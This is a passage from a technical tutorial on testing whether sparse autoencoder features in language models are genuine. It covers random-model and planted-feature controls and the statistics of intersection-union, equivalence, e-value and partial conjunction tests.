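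A latent can also have a high steering score without being selective. For real-estate listings, Kimi K3 accepted a latent that covered more listings but also fired on some other advertisements. This latent steered better than the stricter one that two other agents chose, but the share of broken answers rose from 32.5% to 52.5%. Tan and colleagues record such damage separately and don't subtract it from the steering score.

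A conjunctive test that requires a latent both to fire on a property and to produce it in the output will reject a latent that does only one. The model may still represent the property, with one latent that detects it in the input and another that produces it in the output. A researcher could test the first for sensitivity and specificity and the second for its effect on the text. Even if both passed, the researcher would still have to ablate the first and check whether the second's activation falls to show that the two are connected.

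## Negative and positive controls for the whole procedure

Random directions and null edits are controls for a single intervention and don't test the earlier steps. By the time a researcher ablates a sentiment latent, they have picked it from tens of thousands of others and had a language model name it, and results they have already seen may have influenced their thresholds. Each of these steps can turn noise into an apparent discovery. The researcher has to run the whole procedure on cases where they already know the right answer to learn how often this happens.

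In a *negative control*, the researcher runs the whole procedure on a case that contains no feature of the kind being tested for, so anything it finds is a false positive. In a *positive control*, the researcher runs it on a case they know contains the feature, often because they put it there, so failing to find it is a false negative.

### Randomly initialised transformers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a negative control in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, interpretability has many similar cases, since probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. This position paper proposes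 treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternative accounts of the computation.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also published the weights from before training. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model, with model sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

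| Version | What is random | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Everything |
| Step 0 | All weights, at their values before training | A fixed vector for each token |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights, redrawn with the mean and variance of the trained ones | A fixed vector for each token, and the scale of the trained weights |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and back | The learned token vectors |
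| Noise control | The vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token occurs | The trained weights |

For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 latents and had a language model describe them. They then marked tokens in short passages and had a language model judge from the description whether the marked tokens activate the latent. In the largest model, the ROC-AUC of these judgements was about the same for the trained and random versions, and only the noise control was near chance. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than the noise control was on measures of reconstruction. The gap in description scores between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

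The published examples help explain the high scores. In the step-0 version of the largest model, one latent fired on "papers" and another on "trainers", which are easy to describe and check. Some descriptions were poor. A latent in a fully re-randomised version fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the language model described it as firing on nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

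Heap and colleagues found a measure that did show a difference. Let p be the share of a latent's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token t. The entropy of the latent is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that splits its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it tended to stay low.

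High entropy alone is weak evidence, because the noise control's latents had it too. They fired on many unrelated tokens, so nobody could describe them. The trained version of the largest model also had latents with both high entropy and a good description score. A conjunctive test that requires both separates the trained model from the null models better than either measure does alone. Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary and don't claim that it measures abstractness directly.

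A transformer with random weights is a poor control for ablation because it predicts text too badly to have any sentiment judgement or grammatical preference that an ablation could weaken. Testing the later steps of the procedure therefore requires a null case with a working model.

### Partly random autoencoders

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the trained model and randomises parts of the autoencoder. With a *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions stay at random values and only the encoder is trained. With a *frozen encoder*, each latent's response to the input is random except for its threshold, and the directions are learned. With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can change during training, but each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

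The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five latents that best separate a concept. The editing test swaps latent values so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Its score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts unchanged.

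| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Description scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Guessing would give 0.5. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

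Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, but their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained autoencoder had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better one-latent probing in 21, and better editing in 20. On editing, it beat the frozen encoders and decoders in 20 of 24 comparisons and the soft-frozen decoder in none of 6.

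The soft-frozen decoder may be less random than it sounds. If a direction of length 1 has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, its component perpendicular to that start has length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, and training can point that whole component at a real feature. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, but a latent can be useful for editing without matching a feature that closely.

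The editing test also could show little difference between autoencoders in two of the three layers. Even the fully trained ones scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, and an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it never changes the target and always leaves the other facts alone. One frozen-decoder autoencoder on Llama-3-8B that failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, still scored 0.485 on editing.

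The probing result matters most for candidate selection. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among 73,728 latents, some will match a concept by chance. A researcher whose best sentiment latent classifies reviews with 70% accuracy should therefore compare it with the best latent from a frozen autoencoder, which might score 69%, rather than with the 50% expected from guessing.

Both studies mostly compare average scores, one measure at a time. A conjunctive test also needs the share of candidates from the null case that meet every criterion together. That share could be small even when each average is high, because different latents may do well on different measures.

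### Planted features

Positive controls are harder to find because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses. One option is to use a real model and test for a property that can be checked separately, such as a token's first letter, which Chanin and colleagues studied. Another is to build artificial activations from known directions and see whether the autoencoder recovers those directions.

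Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

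When some features were much rarer than others, which is closer to real data, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common. A search for a rare property could therefore fail because the dictionary never learned it. TopK's advantage may be specific to the artificial data, since on real activations its frozen versions came about as close to its fully trained version as the other types' frozen versions did to theirs.

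### An audit of a toy model

That control covers only the dictionary, but *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026), an audit, also covers ablation and steering. Its tiny model is trained to compress 32 input features into 8 numbers and then restore all 32. Each feature is absent 95% of the time, and some matter more than others. The trained model drops the 10 least important and represents the other 22.

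Bal trained two autoencoders on the 8 numbers, each with 128 latents. One could use 4 latents per input and worked well, and the other could use 13 and was deliberately poor. A feature counted as recovered if the nearest latent's direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. Bal then ablated that latent on inputs containing only feature i, and divided the fall in the model's output for that feature by the average change in its other outputs:

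$$R_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\hat x_i - \hat x_i'\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,\operatorname{mean}_{j \neq i}\,\lvert \hat x_j - \hat x_j' \rvert\,\right]}$$

Here x̂ is the output before ablation and x̂′ is the output after it. If the target falls by 0.7 and the other outputs move by 0.005 on average, this *ablation-specificity ratio* is 140. A ratio near 1 means the ablation changes the other outputs, on average, about as much as the target. The median was 168.8 for the good autoencoder and exactly 0 for the poor one.

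The zeros came from latents that never fired on 500 inputs containing their supposed feature, so there was nothing to ablate. Bal calls these latents *causally inert*. They made up 2 of the 22 nearest matches in the good autoencoder and 17 of 22, or 77%, in the poor one. The abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that passed the 0.90 threshold. However, the detailed account counts all 22 nearest matches and identifies only one of the 17 as above that threshold.

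Bal later repeated the experiment with a fully deterministic procedure, which gives identical results every time on the same software. Fixing the order of the arithmetic changed the trained weights and the figures.

| Measure in the re-run | Good autoencoder | Poor autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Causally inert among those | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median ablation-specificity ratio | 133.8 | 68.3 |

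Bal regards this as an accidental robustness check that the main finding passed. That is generous for the poor autoencoder, whose recovery rose from about 11% of the features in the original experiments to 82% in the re-run. The re-run did still produce nearly perfect matches that never fire, and these inert latents had cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998.

They occur because the model saves space by representing some pairs of features as opposite directions along one line. Features 1 and 8 are such a pair, and the same latent is the nearest match for both. It fires whenever feature 1 is present but never for feature 8, because latents cannot have negative activations. Manually setting the latent below zero still raises the model's output for feature 8, with a specificity of 310. A steering criterion would therefore accept the latent as a match for feature 8, but an ablation criterion would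 reject it.

The matching rule may be partly at fault. A latent that never fires for feature 8 can't help reconstruct it, so unless the autoencoder reconstructs feature 8 badly, other latents must be reconstructing it. A rule that took the sign into account might have found one of them.

The audit's most instructive mistake also involved a sign. Bal's first steering code always increased the latent. In a small test model whose matching latent pointed away from the feature, this pushed the output into the range that the model's last step clips to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Bal noticed the mistake because the true effect was known to be positive. On a real model, the same zero would have looked like good evidence that the feature had no effect. The corrected code requires the user to supply the sign.

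This is a toy setting, with 22 represented features and one training run per autoencoder in the re-run, so its percentages are not estimates for production models. Bal also tried the audit on a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a looser threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of those matches was inert, which is compatible with a true rate of inert matches anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

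### When a negative control is too strong

A random transformer is not an empty one, and Heap and colleagues discuss this themselves. Suppose the vector for a token is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz + ε, where z is mostly zeros and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed, but the coefficients z are the same, so an autoencoder could still recover z. The "papers" latent in the untrained model responds to a real feature of the input, the presence of that word. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network made its outputs look sparser even when its inputs were pure noise, so random networks may add structure as well as preserve it. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

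Whether a random transformer is a fair control therefore depends on the hypothesis. The claim that a latent fires on the word "papers" can be true of a random model, so counting that as a false positive would wrongly fault a sound procedure. But if the claim is that the model has learned to represent praise in many different wordings, a random model that passes does reveal a fault. The subject matter also makes a difference. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that rare elements of language, such as unusual words, already correspond to meaningful concepts, whereas a useful chess concept like a fork need not be rare.

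Lamsiyah and colleagues propose that a control should preserve whatever would stay the same if the claim were true. A grammatical feature, for example, should keep tracking its contrast when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not stay active when that word is removed. They also note that randomising the model and randomising the autoencoder test different sources of apparent interpretability. For the sentiment latent, a random model with learned token vectors would show how much of the result word meanings alone could produce. If its best latent separates "delicious" from "disgusting" but not "not bad at all" from "not good at all", then the sentiment latent's success on the first pair supports only a claim about words. Another control is to shuffle the labels "favourable" and "unfavourable" among the reviews before selection, which shows how many candidates pass by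 chance.

### Reading the two controls together

Let s be the procedure's power, meaning the share of known features that pass the whole procedure, and let f be the share of null-case candidates that pass. If these rates also hold in a real model, a pass multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by s/f, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f). The table shows the four possible outcomes with made-up rates.

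| Known features | Null case | s and f | A pass on a real model | A failure on a real model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly found | Almost nothing passes | 0.8, 0.05 | Strong support (odds × 16) | Counts against the hypothesis (× 0.21) |
| Mostly found | Many candidates pass | 0.8, 0.7 | Hardly any support (× 1.1) | Weak evidence against (× 0.67) |
| Mostly missed | Almost nothing passes | 0.1, 0.01 | Strong support, but rare (× 10) | Almost uninformative (× 0.91) |
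| Mostly missed | Passes just as often | 0.3, 0.3 | Uninformative (× 1) | Uninformative (× 1) |

These rates may not hold for real features. Planted features are usually cleaner than real ones, which makes s too high, and a null case made of pure noise is easier to reject than one with realistic structure, which makes f too low. Both errors make a pass look like stronger evidence than it is.

Ma and colleagues report no test of a known feature, so the failure of all 248 reasoning candidates they tested could belong to the first row or the third.

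Lee and colleagues describe the one case that met all four of their criteria as a positive control, because it shows that the criteria can be met. But they identified that case using the same criteria, so it cannot show how often the criteria would detect a real feature. To build a planted positive control, researchers would train a model to represent names along a chosen direction, then check whether the procedure finds that direction without having it as an input.

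## The statistics of requiring every criterion to pass

A latent's score on any criterion comes from a sample of texts, so it can exceed a threshold by luck. If the true value is exactly at the threshold, the measured value will be above it about half the time. Researchers can keep false passes rare by replacing each plain comparison with a statistical test. They then have to decide how strict each test should be when a feature must pass all of them, and work out how often a genuine feature would do so.

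### The intersection-union test

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, studied this problem for products such as upholstery fabric, which has to meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and flammability. A buyer wants to limit the risk of accepting fabric that falls short on any of them. The null hypothesis is therefore that the fabric fails at least one standard, and the alternative is that it meets them all. For a feature with K criteria, this becomes

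$$H_0 = \bigcup_{k=1}^{K} H_{0k}, \qquad H_1 = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} H_{1k}$$

where H₀ₖ means that the feature fails criterion k and H₁ₖ means that it meets it. The researcher tests each criterion at the same level α, often 0.05, so a feature that fails the criterion has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. The *intersection-union test* rejects H₀ only if every one of these tests rejects its own null hypothesis.

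Researchers who run several tests usually have to make each one stricter, but they don't have to here. Suppose H₀ is true, so the feature fails some criterion j. Then

$$P(\text{all } K \text{ tests pass}) \le P(\text{test } j \text{ passes}) \le \alpha$$

The tests can all pass only if test j passes, which happens with probability at most α. This argument doesn't assume that the tests are independent, so they can all use the same texts. It also makes the largest of the separate p-values a joint p-value. Each separate p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the feature only just fails that criterion. A sentiment latent with p-values of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03 on three criteria has a joint p-value of 0.03.

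Berger shows that the risk of a false pass is highest, close to α, when a feature just misses one criterion and easily meets the others. If a feature fails all three criteria and the tests are independent, the risk is only 0.05³, or 0.000125. So the joint test easily rejects a latent unrelated to sentiment, and it is most likely to wrongly pass one that narrowly misses the selectivity criterion but meets the others.

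The same reasoning applies to drug trials with *co-primary endpoints*, where a drug must show a benefit on every one of several outcomes. The US FDA lists this in draft guidance among the cases where the error rate is not inflated or needs no statistical adjustment.

Brain imaging researchers looking for areas that respond to both task A and task B often used a more lenient test, whose null hypothesis was that an area responds to neither task. Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005) point out in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic* that rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the area responds to at least one of the tasks. They surveyed published studies and found that researchers very often misread the result as evidence that the area responds to both.

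With three independent criteria, the lenient test would pass a feature if all three p-values were below 0.37, the cube root of 0.05. A feature with a p-value of 0.3 on every criterion would pass, although none of its results is convincing. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions that researchers may raise the level of each test to make up for low power. But if they raise it to 0.37, a feature that narrowly fails a single criterion can have a 37% chance of passing.

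### The cost in power

A genuine feature also has to pass every test, and each one is another chance to fail. If the tests are independent, the joint power, or the probability that the feature passes them all, is the product of their separate powers. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), a guide to planning experiments with several outcomes, calls this probability *complete power*.

| Power of each test | Joint power, three criteria | Joint power, five criteria |
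|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

A power of 0.8 is a common target for a single test. With five criteria at that power, a study would reject two out of three genuine features. To get a joint power of 0.8 with three criteria, each test needs a power of about 0.93, which takes roughly 56% more texts than a power of 0.8 does. With five criteria it takes about 82% more. (Both figures assume one-sided tests at 0.05 on approximately normal averages.)

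Combining the same tests more cleverly is unlikely to recover much of this loss. Berger uses a theorem by Lehmann to show that, under certain conditions, the intersection-union test is the most powerful of the tests in which improving a measurement can never turn a pass into a failure. A researcher who wants more power therefore needs more data, less noisy measurements or fewer criteria. Composite scores, which let a strong result offset a weak one, would pass more features but would not show that a feature meets every criterion.

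The joint power also depends on whether the tests tend to pass on the same samples. For three tests with a power of 0.8 each, it ranges from 0.4, if no two tests ever fail on the same sample, to 0.8, if the tests always pass or fail together. If the test statistics are normal and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the joint power is about 0.61, compared with 0.51 for independent tests.

Adding a criterion that measures nearly the same thing as another reduces power only slightly, but it also rules out few additional false hypotheses. For example, Lee and colleagues' ranking criterion removed few of the cases that had passed on log-probability.

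Results on the necessity and selectivity tests may be negatively correlated. If a sample happens to contain texts on which any edit has a large effect, ablation will appear to change the target behaviour more and also do more damage to everything else. The feature is then more likely to pass the necessity test and more likely to fail the selectivity test, so the joint power can be lower than the product of the two tests' individual powers.

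Joint power can never exceed the power of the weakest test. If the selectivity test has a power of 0.3, at most 30% of genuine features can pass, however much data the researcher collects for the other criteria. A study that finds no passing features therefore needs to report its joint power, because low power would explain the result even if some of the features were genuine.

### Why a non-significant result does not show selectivity

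Necessity and sufficiency require an effect, so a significant result supports them. Selectivity requires that an edit has almost no effect on other behaviour. A non-significant result in a test for such an effect is not enough to pass this criterion, because a negative result in an ordinary two-sided test does not prove equivalence, as Wellek and Blettner explain in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials*.

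Small samples make this criterion too easy to pass. Suppose that ablating the sentiment latent lowers the log-probability of correct answers to factual questions by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across questions. This is a substantial side effect, which reduces a typical answer's probability by about 26%. With only 10 questions, a test at the 0.05 level would fail to detect it about 85% of the time, and the latent would pass as selective.

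Large samples make the criterion too hard to pass. If the average fall is only 0.01, which multiplies the probability by 0.99, a test on 100,000 answers will detect it almost nine times out of ten. The latent would then fail because of a side effect too small to matter.

A stricter α makes this criterion easier to pass, although it makes other criteria harder. With 100 questions and a true fall of 0.3, the latent passes about 15% of the time at the 0.05 level. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) use a level of 0.00025 for a criterion of this kind, alongside a cap on the average change. At that level, the same latent would pass this criterion about 75% of the time.

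Counting a non-significant result as a pass removes the guarantee of the intersection-union test. The proof assumes that a feature which doesn't meet a criterion passes its test with probability at most α. But a latent with a slight side effect gets a non-significant result, and so passes, with probability close to 1 − α, or 95% when α is 0.05. If it easily meets the other criteria, its chance of wrongly passing the whole set is also close to 95%.

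### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the side effect is large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the smallest change that would count against selectivity. If μ is the true average change, the null hypothesis is that μ is at or below −δ or at or above δ. The test has two parts, one for each side:

$$t_1 = \frac{\bar m + \delta}{SE}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{\delta - \bar m}{SE}$$

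Here m̄ is the measured average change and SE is its standard error. If t₁ is large, the change is very unlikely to be as low as −δ, and if t₂ is large, it is very unlikely to be as high as δ. The researcher declares equivalence only if both one-sided tests reject at level α. For large samples and α = 0.05, t₁ and t₂ must both exceed about 1.65. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the average change to lie entirely between −δ and δ.

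The two parts need no correction because this is another intersection-union test. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) uses this idea to simplify and unify the tests of whether a generic drug is practically equivalent to the brand-name version. Regulators in the United States and Europe require evidence of this equivalence before they approve most generics.

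For the sentiment latent, let δ be 0.1, which allows the probability of a typical correct answer to fall or rise by about 10%. Suppose that ablation changes the log-probability by −0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across questions. With 400 questions, the standard error is 0.4/√400 = 0.02, so

$$t_1 = \frac{-0.02 + 0.1}{0.02} = 4, \qquad t_2 = \frac{0.1 + 0.02}{0.02} = 6$$

Both values are well above 1.65, so the latent meets the criterion. The table shows what the same average and standard deviation would imply for other sample sizes.

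| Questions | 90% interval for the average change | Ordinary test of "no effect" | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.157 to 0.117 | p = 0.80 | Equivalence not shown |
| 400 | −0.053 to 0.013 | p = 0.32 | Equivalence shown |
| 10,000 | −0.027 to −0.013 | p < 0.001 | Equivalence shown |

A researcher who treated a non-significant result as a pass would accept the latent with 25 questions and reject it with 10,000. The equivalence test does the reverse, so collecting more data makes a selective feature more likely to pass.

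With 25 questions, the latent couldn't have passed even if the measured change had been zero, because the interval would still have run from −0.137 to 0.137. If the true side effect is zero, reaching a power of 0.8 takes about 140 questions. Halving the margin quadruples that number, so researchers may be tempted to choose a wide margin. They should set the margin before seeing the results and justify it, for example as a fixed fraction of the effect the feature must have on its target.

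The average change can also be zero when ablation affects every answer, for example if it raises the log-probability by 1 on half the questions and lowers it by 1 on the other half. A second criterion could require the average absolute change to be below a margin. This needs only one one-sided test, since an absolute change can't be negative. Both tests also require the questions to be roughly independent. A thousand questions from the same template may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones, in which case the usual formula underestimates the standard error.

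### Searching over layers

The guarantee of the intersection-union test covers one feature in one layer with one set of conditions. Suppose a researcher tests the best sentiment latent in each of four layers and announces a success if any of them passes at 0.05. If each latent narrowly fails one criterion and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^4 \approx 0.19$$

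Tests in different layers are rarely independent, because later layers receive much of the same information as earlier ones. If the tests tend to pass together, the chance of at least one false pass is lower than it would be for independent tests. For four tests at the 0.05 level, that chance can't exceed 4 × 0.05 = 0.20, however the tests depend on each other.

This is a *union-intersection* test, which passes if any one of its component tests passes. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) distinguishes the two types of test because combining tests at level α in this way gives an overall error rate above α. The Bonferroni correction fixes this by testing each of M layers at α/M. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives a short proof that the chance of at least one false pass is then at most the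 sum of M terms of α/M, which is α. With four layers and α = 0.05, a layer would pass only if its joint p-value were at most 0.0125.

The criteria also have to hold in the same layer. In this invented example, each criterion has a very small p-value somewhere:

| Layer | Necessity | Sufficiency | Selectivity | Largest p-value in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
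| 12 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.60 |
| 24 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The researcher should first take the largest p-value within each layer, then multiply the smallest of these by four to correct for the search. The smallest is 0.03, from layer 24, and the corrected value is 0.12, so the researcher can't confirm the hypothesis. Taking the best p-value for each criterion first would give 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, which all stay below 0.05 after the same correction. But these come from three different latents, so they don't show that any single latent meets every criterion.

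Mixing layers makes false passes more likely even if every latent is useless. If all three criteria narrowly fail in all four layers and every test is independent, the chance that some layer passes all three is about 0.0005. The chance that each criterion passes in at least one layer is about 0.006 (0.19³), about 13 times as high.

The same correction applies to steering strengths, pooling rules or anything else the researcher varies until a feature passes. Lowering α reduces power, and it makes a criterion that requires a non-significant result easier to pass rather than harder. The researcher can instead choose the layer on separate validation data and run one test on fresh texts at the full 0.05.

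### Controlling false discoveries among many features

When a researcher tests 100 candidates and could confirm several, the proportion of false features among those confirmed matters more than the chance of a single mistake. If none of the 100 is genuine but each narrowly misses just one criterion, about five will pass at the 0.05 level. Methods that control the *false discovery rate* limit the expected proportion of false features among those confirmed. Each candidate's joint p-value can be used in these methods like any other p-value, but two recent papers use other approaches that suit autoencoders.

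Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses *knockoffs*, which are artificial copies of the latents. The copies imitate the latents' correlations with each other, but the method generates them without looking at the labels. They therefore contain no information about whether a text is favourable beyond what the real latents already contain. The researcher fits one classifier to the real latents and their copies together, then compares the weight β of each latent with the weight β̃ of its copy:

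$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If latent j adds nothing to the other latents' information about sentiment, it is interchangeable with its copy, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many useless latents have W at or above t. The method keeps every latent with W at or above a threshold τ. Let N₋(t) be the number of latents at or below −t and N₊(t) the number at or above t. The researcher tries each observed size of W as t and sets τ to the smallest one for which

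$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this to one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews. The dictionary had 32,768 latents, too many to estimate their correlations reliably, so he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. By the formula, at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower.

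The guarantee that false discoveries stay below 10% depends on how closely the copies resemble the real latents. Enkhbayar draws the copies from a normal distribution, which he describes as a surrogate, but autoencoder latents are never negative and are zero on many inputs. Latent 26371, for example, fires on only 5.2% of inputs, while a normal copy would almost never be exactly zero. The classifier may be able to use this difference, in which case a useless latent is no longer interchangeable with its copy. The copies also vary with the random seed, and he reports results for only one.

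Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information relevant to the task and that the other 75% do not. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not how many genuine features it misses. Two latents that carry the same information can both miss the threshold, since neither adds much to the other.

He also reports that the selected latents' average W is 5.4 times the average absolute value of W among the rest. Some of that gap arises because he selected them for their high W. If all the values were normally distributed noise, selecting the top quarter would still give a ratio of about 2.

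As Enkhbayar acknowledges, even a valid selection would show only an association with the labels. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) instead tests necessity by comparing paired ablations. The evidence for each candidate is an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Without a real effect, the chance that the e-value reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20.

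One way to build such a number is to bet against the null hypothesis. A researcher ablates the candidate on one text after another and compares each effect with that of a control edit. Under the null hypothesis, the candidate has the larger effect at most half the time. The stake starts at 1, rises by 50% each time the candidate has the larger effect, and falls by 50% each time it doesn't. If the null hypothesis is true, the stake can't grow on average. After eight wins in a row it would be 25.6, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at 0.05.

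A stake that changes with each new observation is an *e-process*. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%, so the researcher can look at the results after every ablation and stop at any time. Doing that with ordinary p-values would increase the error rate. In a conjunctive test, the smallest of a feature's e-values across the criteria is a valid e-value for the joint null hypothesis, for the same reason that the largest p-value is a valid joint p-value.

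To handle many candidates, Khera uses a procedure called e-BH. It sorts K candidates from the highest e-value to the lowest and finds the largest k for which

$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

It then accepts the first k candidates. The false discovery rate stays at or below α no matter how the e-values depend on each other, which is useful because latents in the same dictionary are often related.

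On an artificial task where Khera knew the right answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs, and it recovered features in proportion to the size of their causal effect. He then tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on *indirect object identification*, which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Six passed at α = 0.05, which required each to have an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. The simple betting scheme would need 15 wins in a row to reach that. Five of the six features already had published interpretations that fit the task.

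Knockoffs based on a normal distribution found no latents on the same data. They test whether a latent adds information about a label, while Khera's procedure tests whether removing a latent weakens the model's performance, so this result doesn't necessarily make knockoffs a worse test. The numerator of Enkhbayar's threshold formula is also at least 1, so at q = 0.05 the formula must select at least 20 latents or none. If Khera used the same rule and level, knockoffs could not have returned only the six latents that his procedure found.

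Published interpretations are helpful but imperfect evidence that the six are correct, since earlier researchers may also have made mistakes. The procedure also tests only necessity, so testing selectivity would require a separate criterion.

### Partial conjunctions across phenomena

Requiring a feature to pass on every phenomenon as well as every criterion can be too demanding. If the test has a power of 0.8 on each of 13 independent phenomena, a feature that works on all of them has a 0.8¹³, or about 5%, chance of passing on all of them. It may be more useful to test whether the feature works on at least a certain number of phenomena.

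Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005), in *Conjunction revisited*, reformulated conjunctions in brain imaging in this way, as claims that k or more effects are present. Benjamini and Heller developed the idea into the *partial conjunction test* in *Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses* (2008). For n phenomena, the null hypothesis is that the feature works on fewer than u of them. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. In the simplest version, which uses the Bonferroni correction, the p-value for "at least u out of n" is

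$$p^{u/n} = (n - u + 1)\,p_{(u)}$$

where p₍ᵤ₎ is the u-th smallest p-value. (A result above 1 counts as 1.)

To see why this works, suppose the feature works on at most u − 1 of the n phenomena. It then fails on at least n − u + 1, so we can pick that many failures and leave u − 1 other phenomena. If u of the p-values are below some cutoff c, at least one of them must belong to a chosen failure. The chance of that is at most (n − u + 1)c, whether or not the phenomena are independent.

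When u = 1, the formula multiplies the smallest p-value by n and tests whether the feature works on anything. When u = n, it gives the largest p-value, as in the intersection-union test.

Suppose a researcher tests one latent on 13 grammatical phenomena and, for each phenomenon, takes the largest p-value across the criteria. The sorted values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.005, 0.012, 0.03, 0.08, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7.

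| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 13 | 13 × 0.0001 | 0.0013 |
| At least 4 of 13 | 10 × 0.002 | 0.020 |
| At least 7 of 13 | 7 × 0.005 | 0.035 |
| At least 8 of 13 | 6 × 0.012 | 0.072 |
| All 13 | 1 × 0.7 | 0.7 |

At the 0.05 level, the researcher can claim that the latent works on at least seven phenomena. Nine of the 13 separate p-values are below 0.05, but that count doesn't correct for tests that pass by chance.

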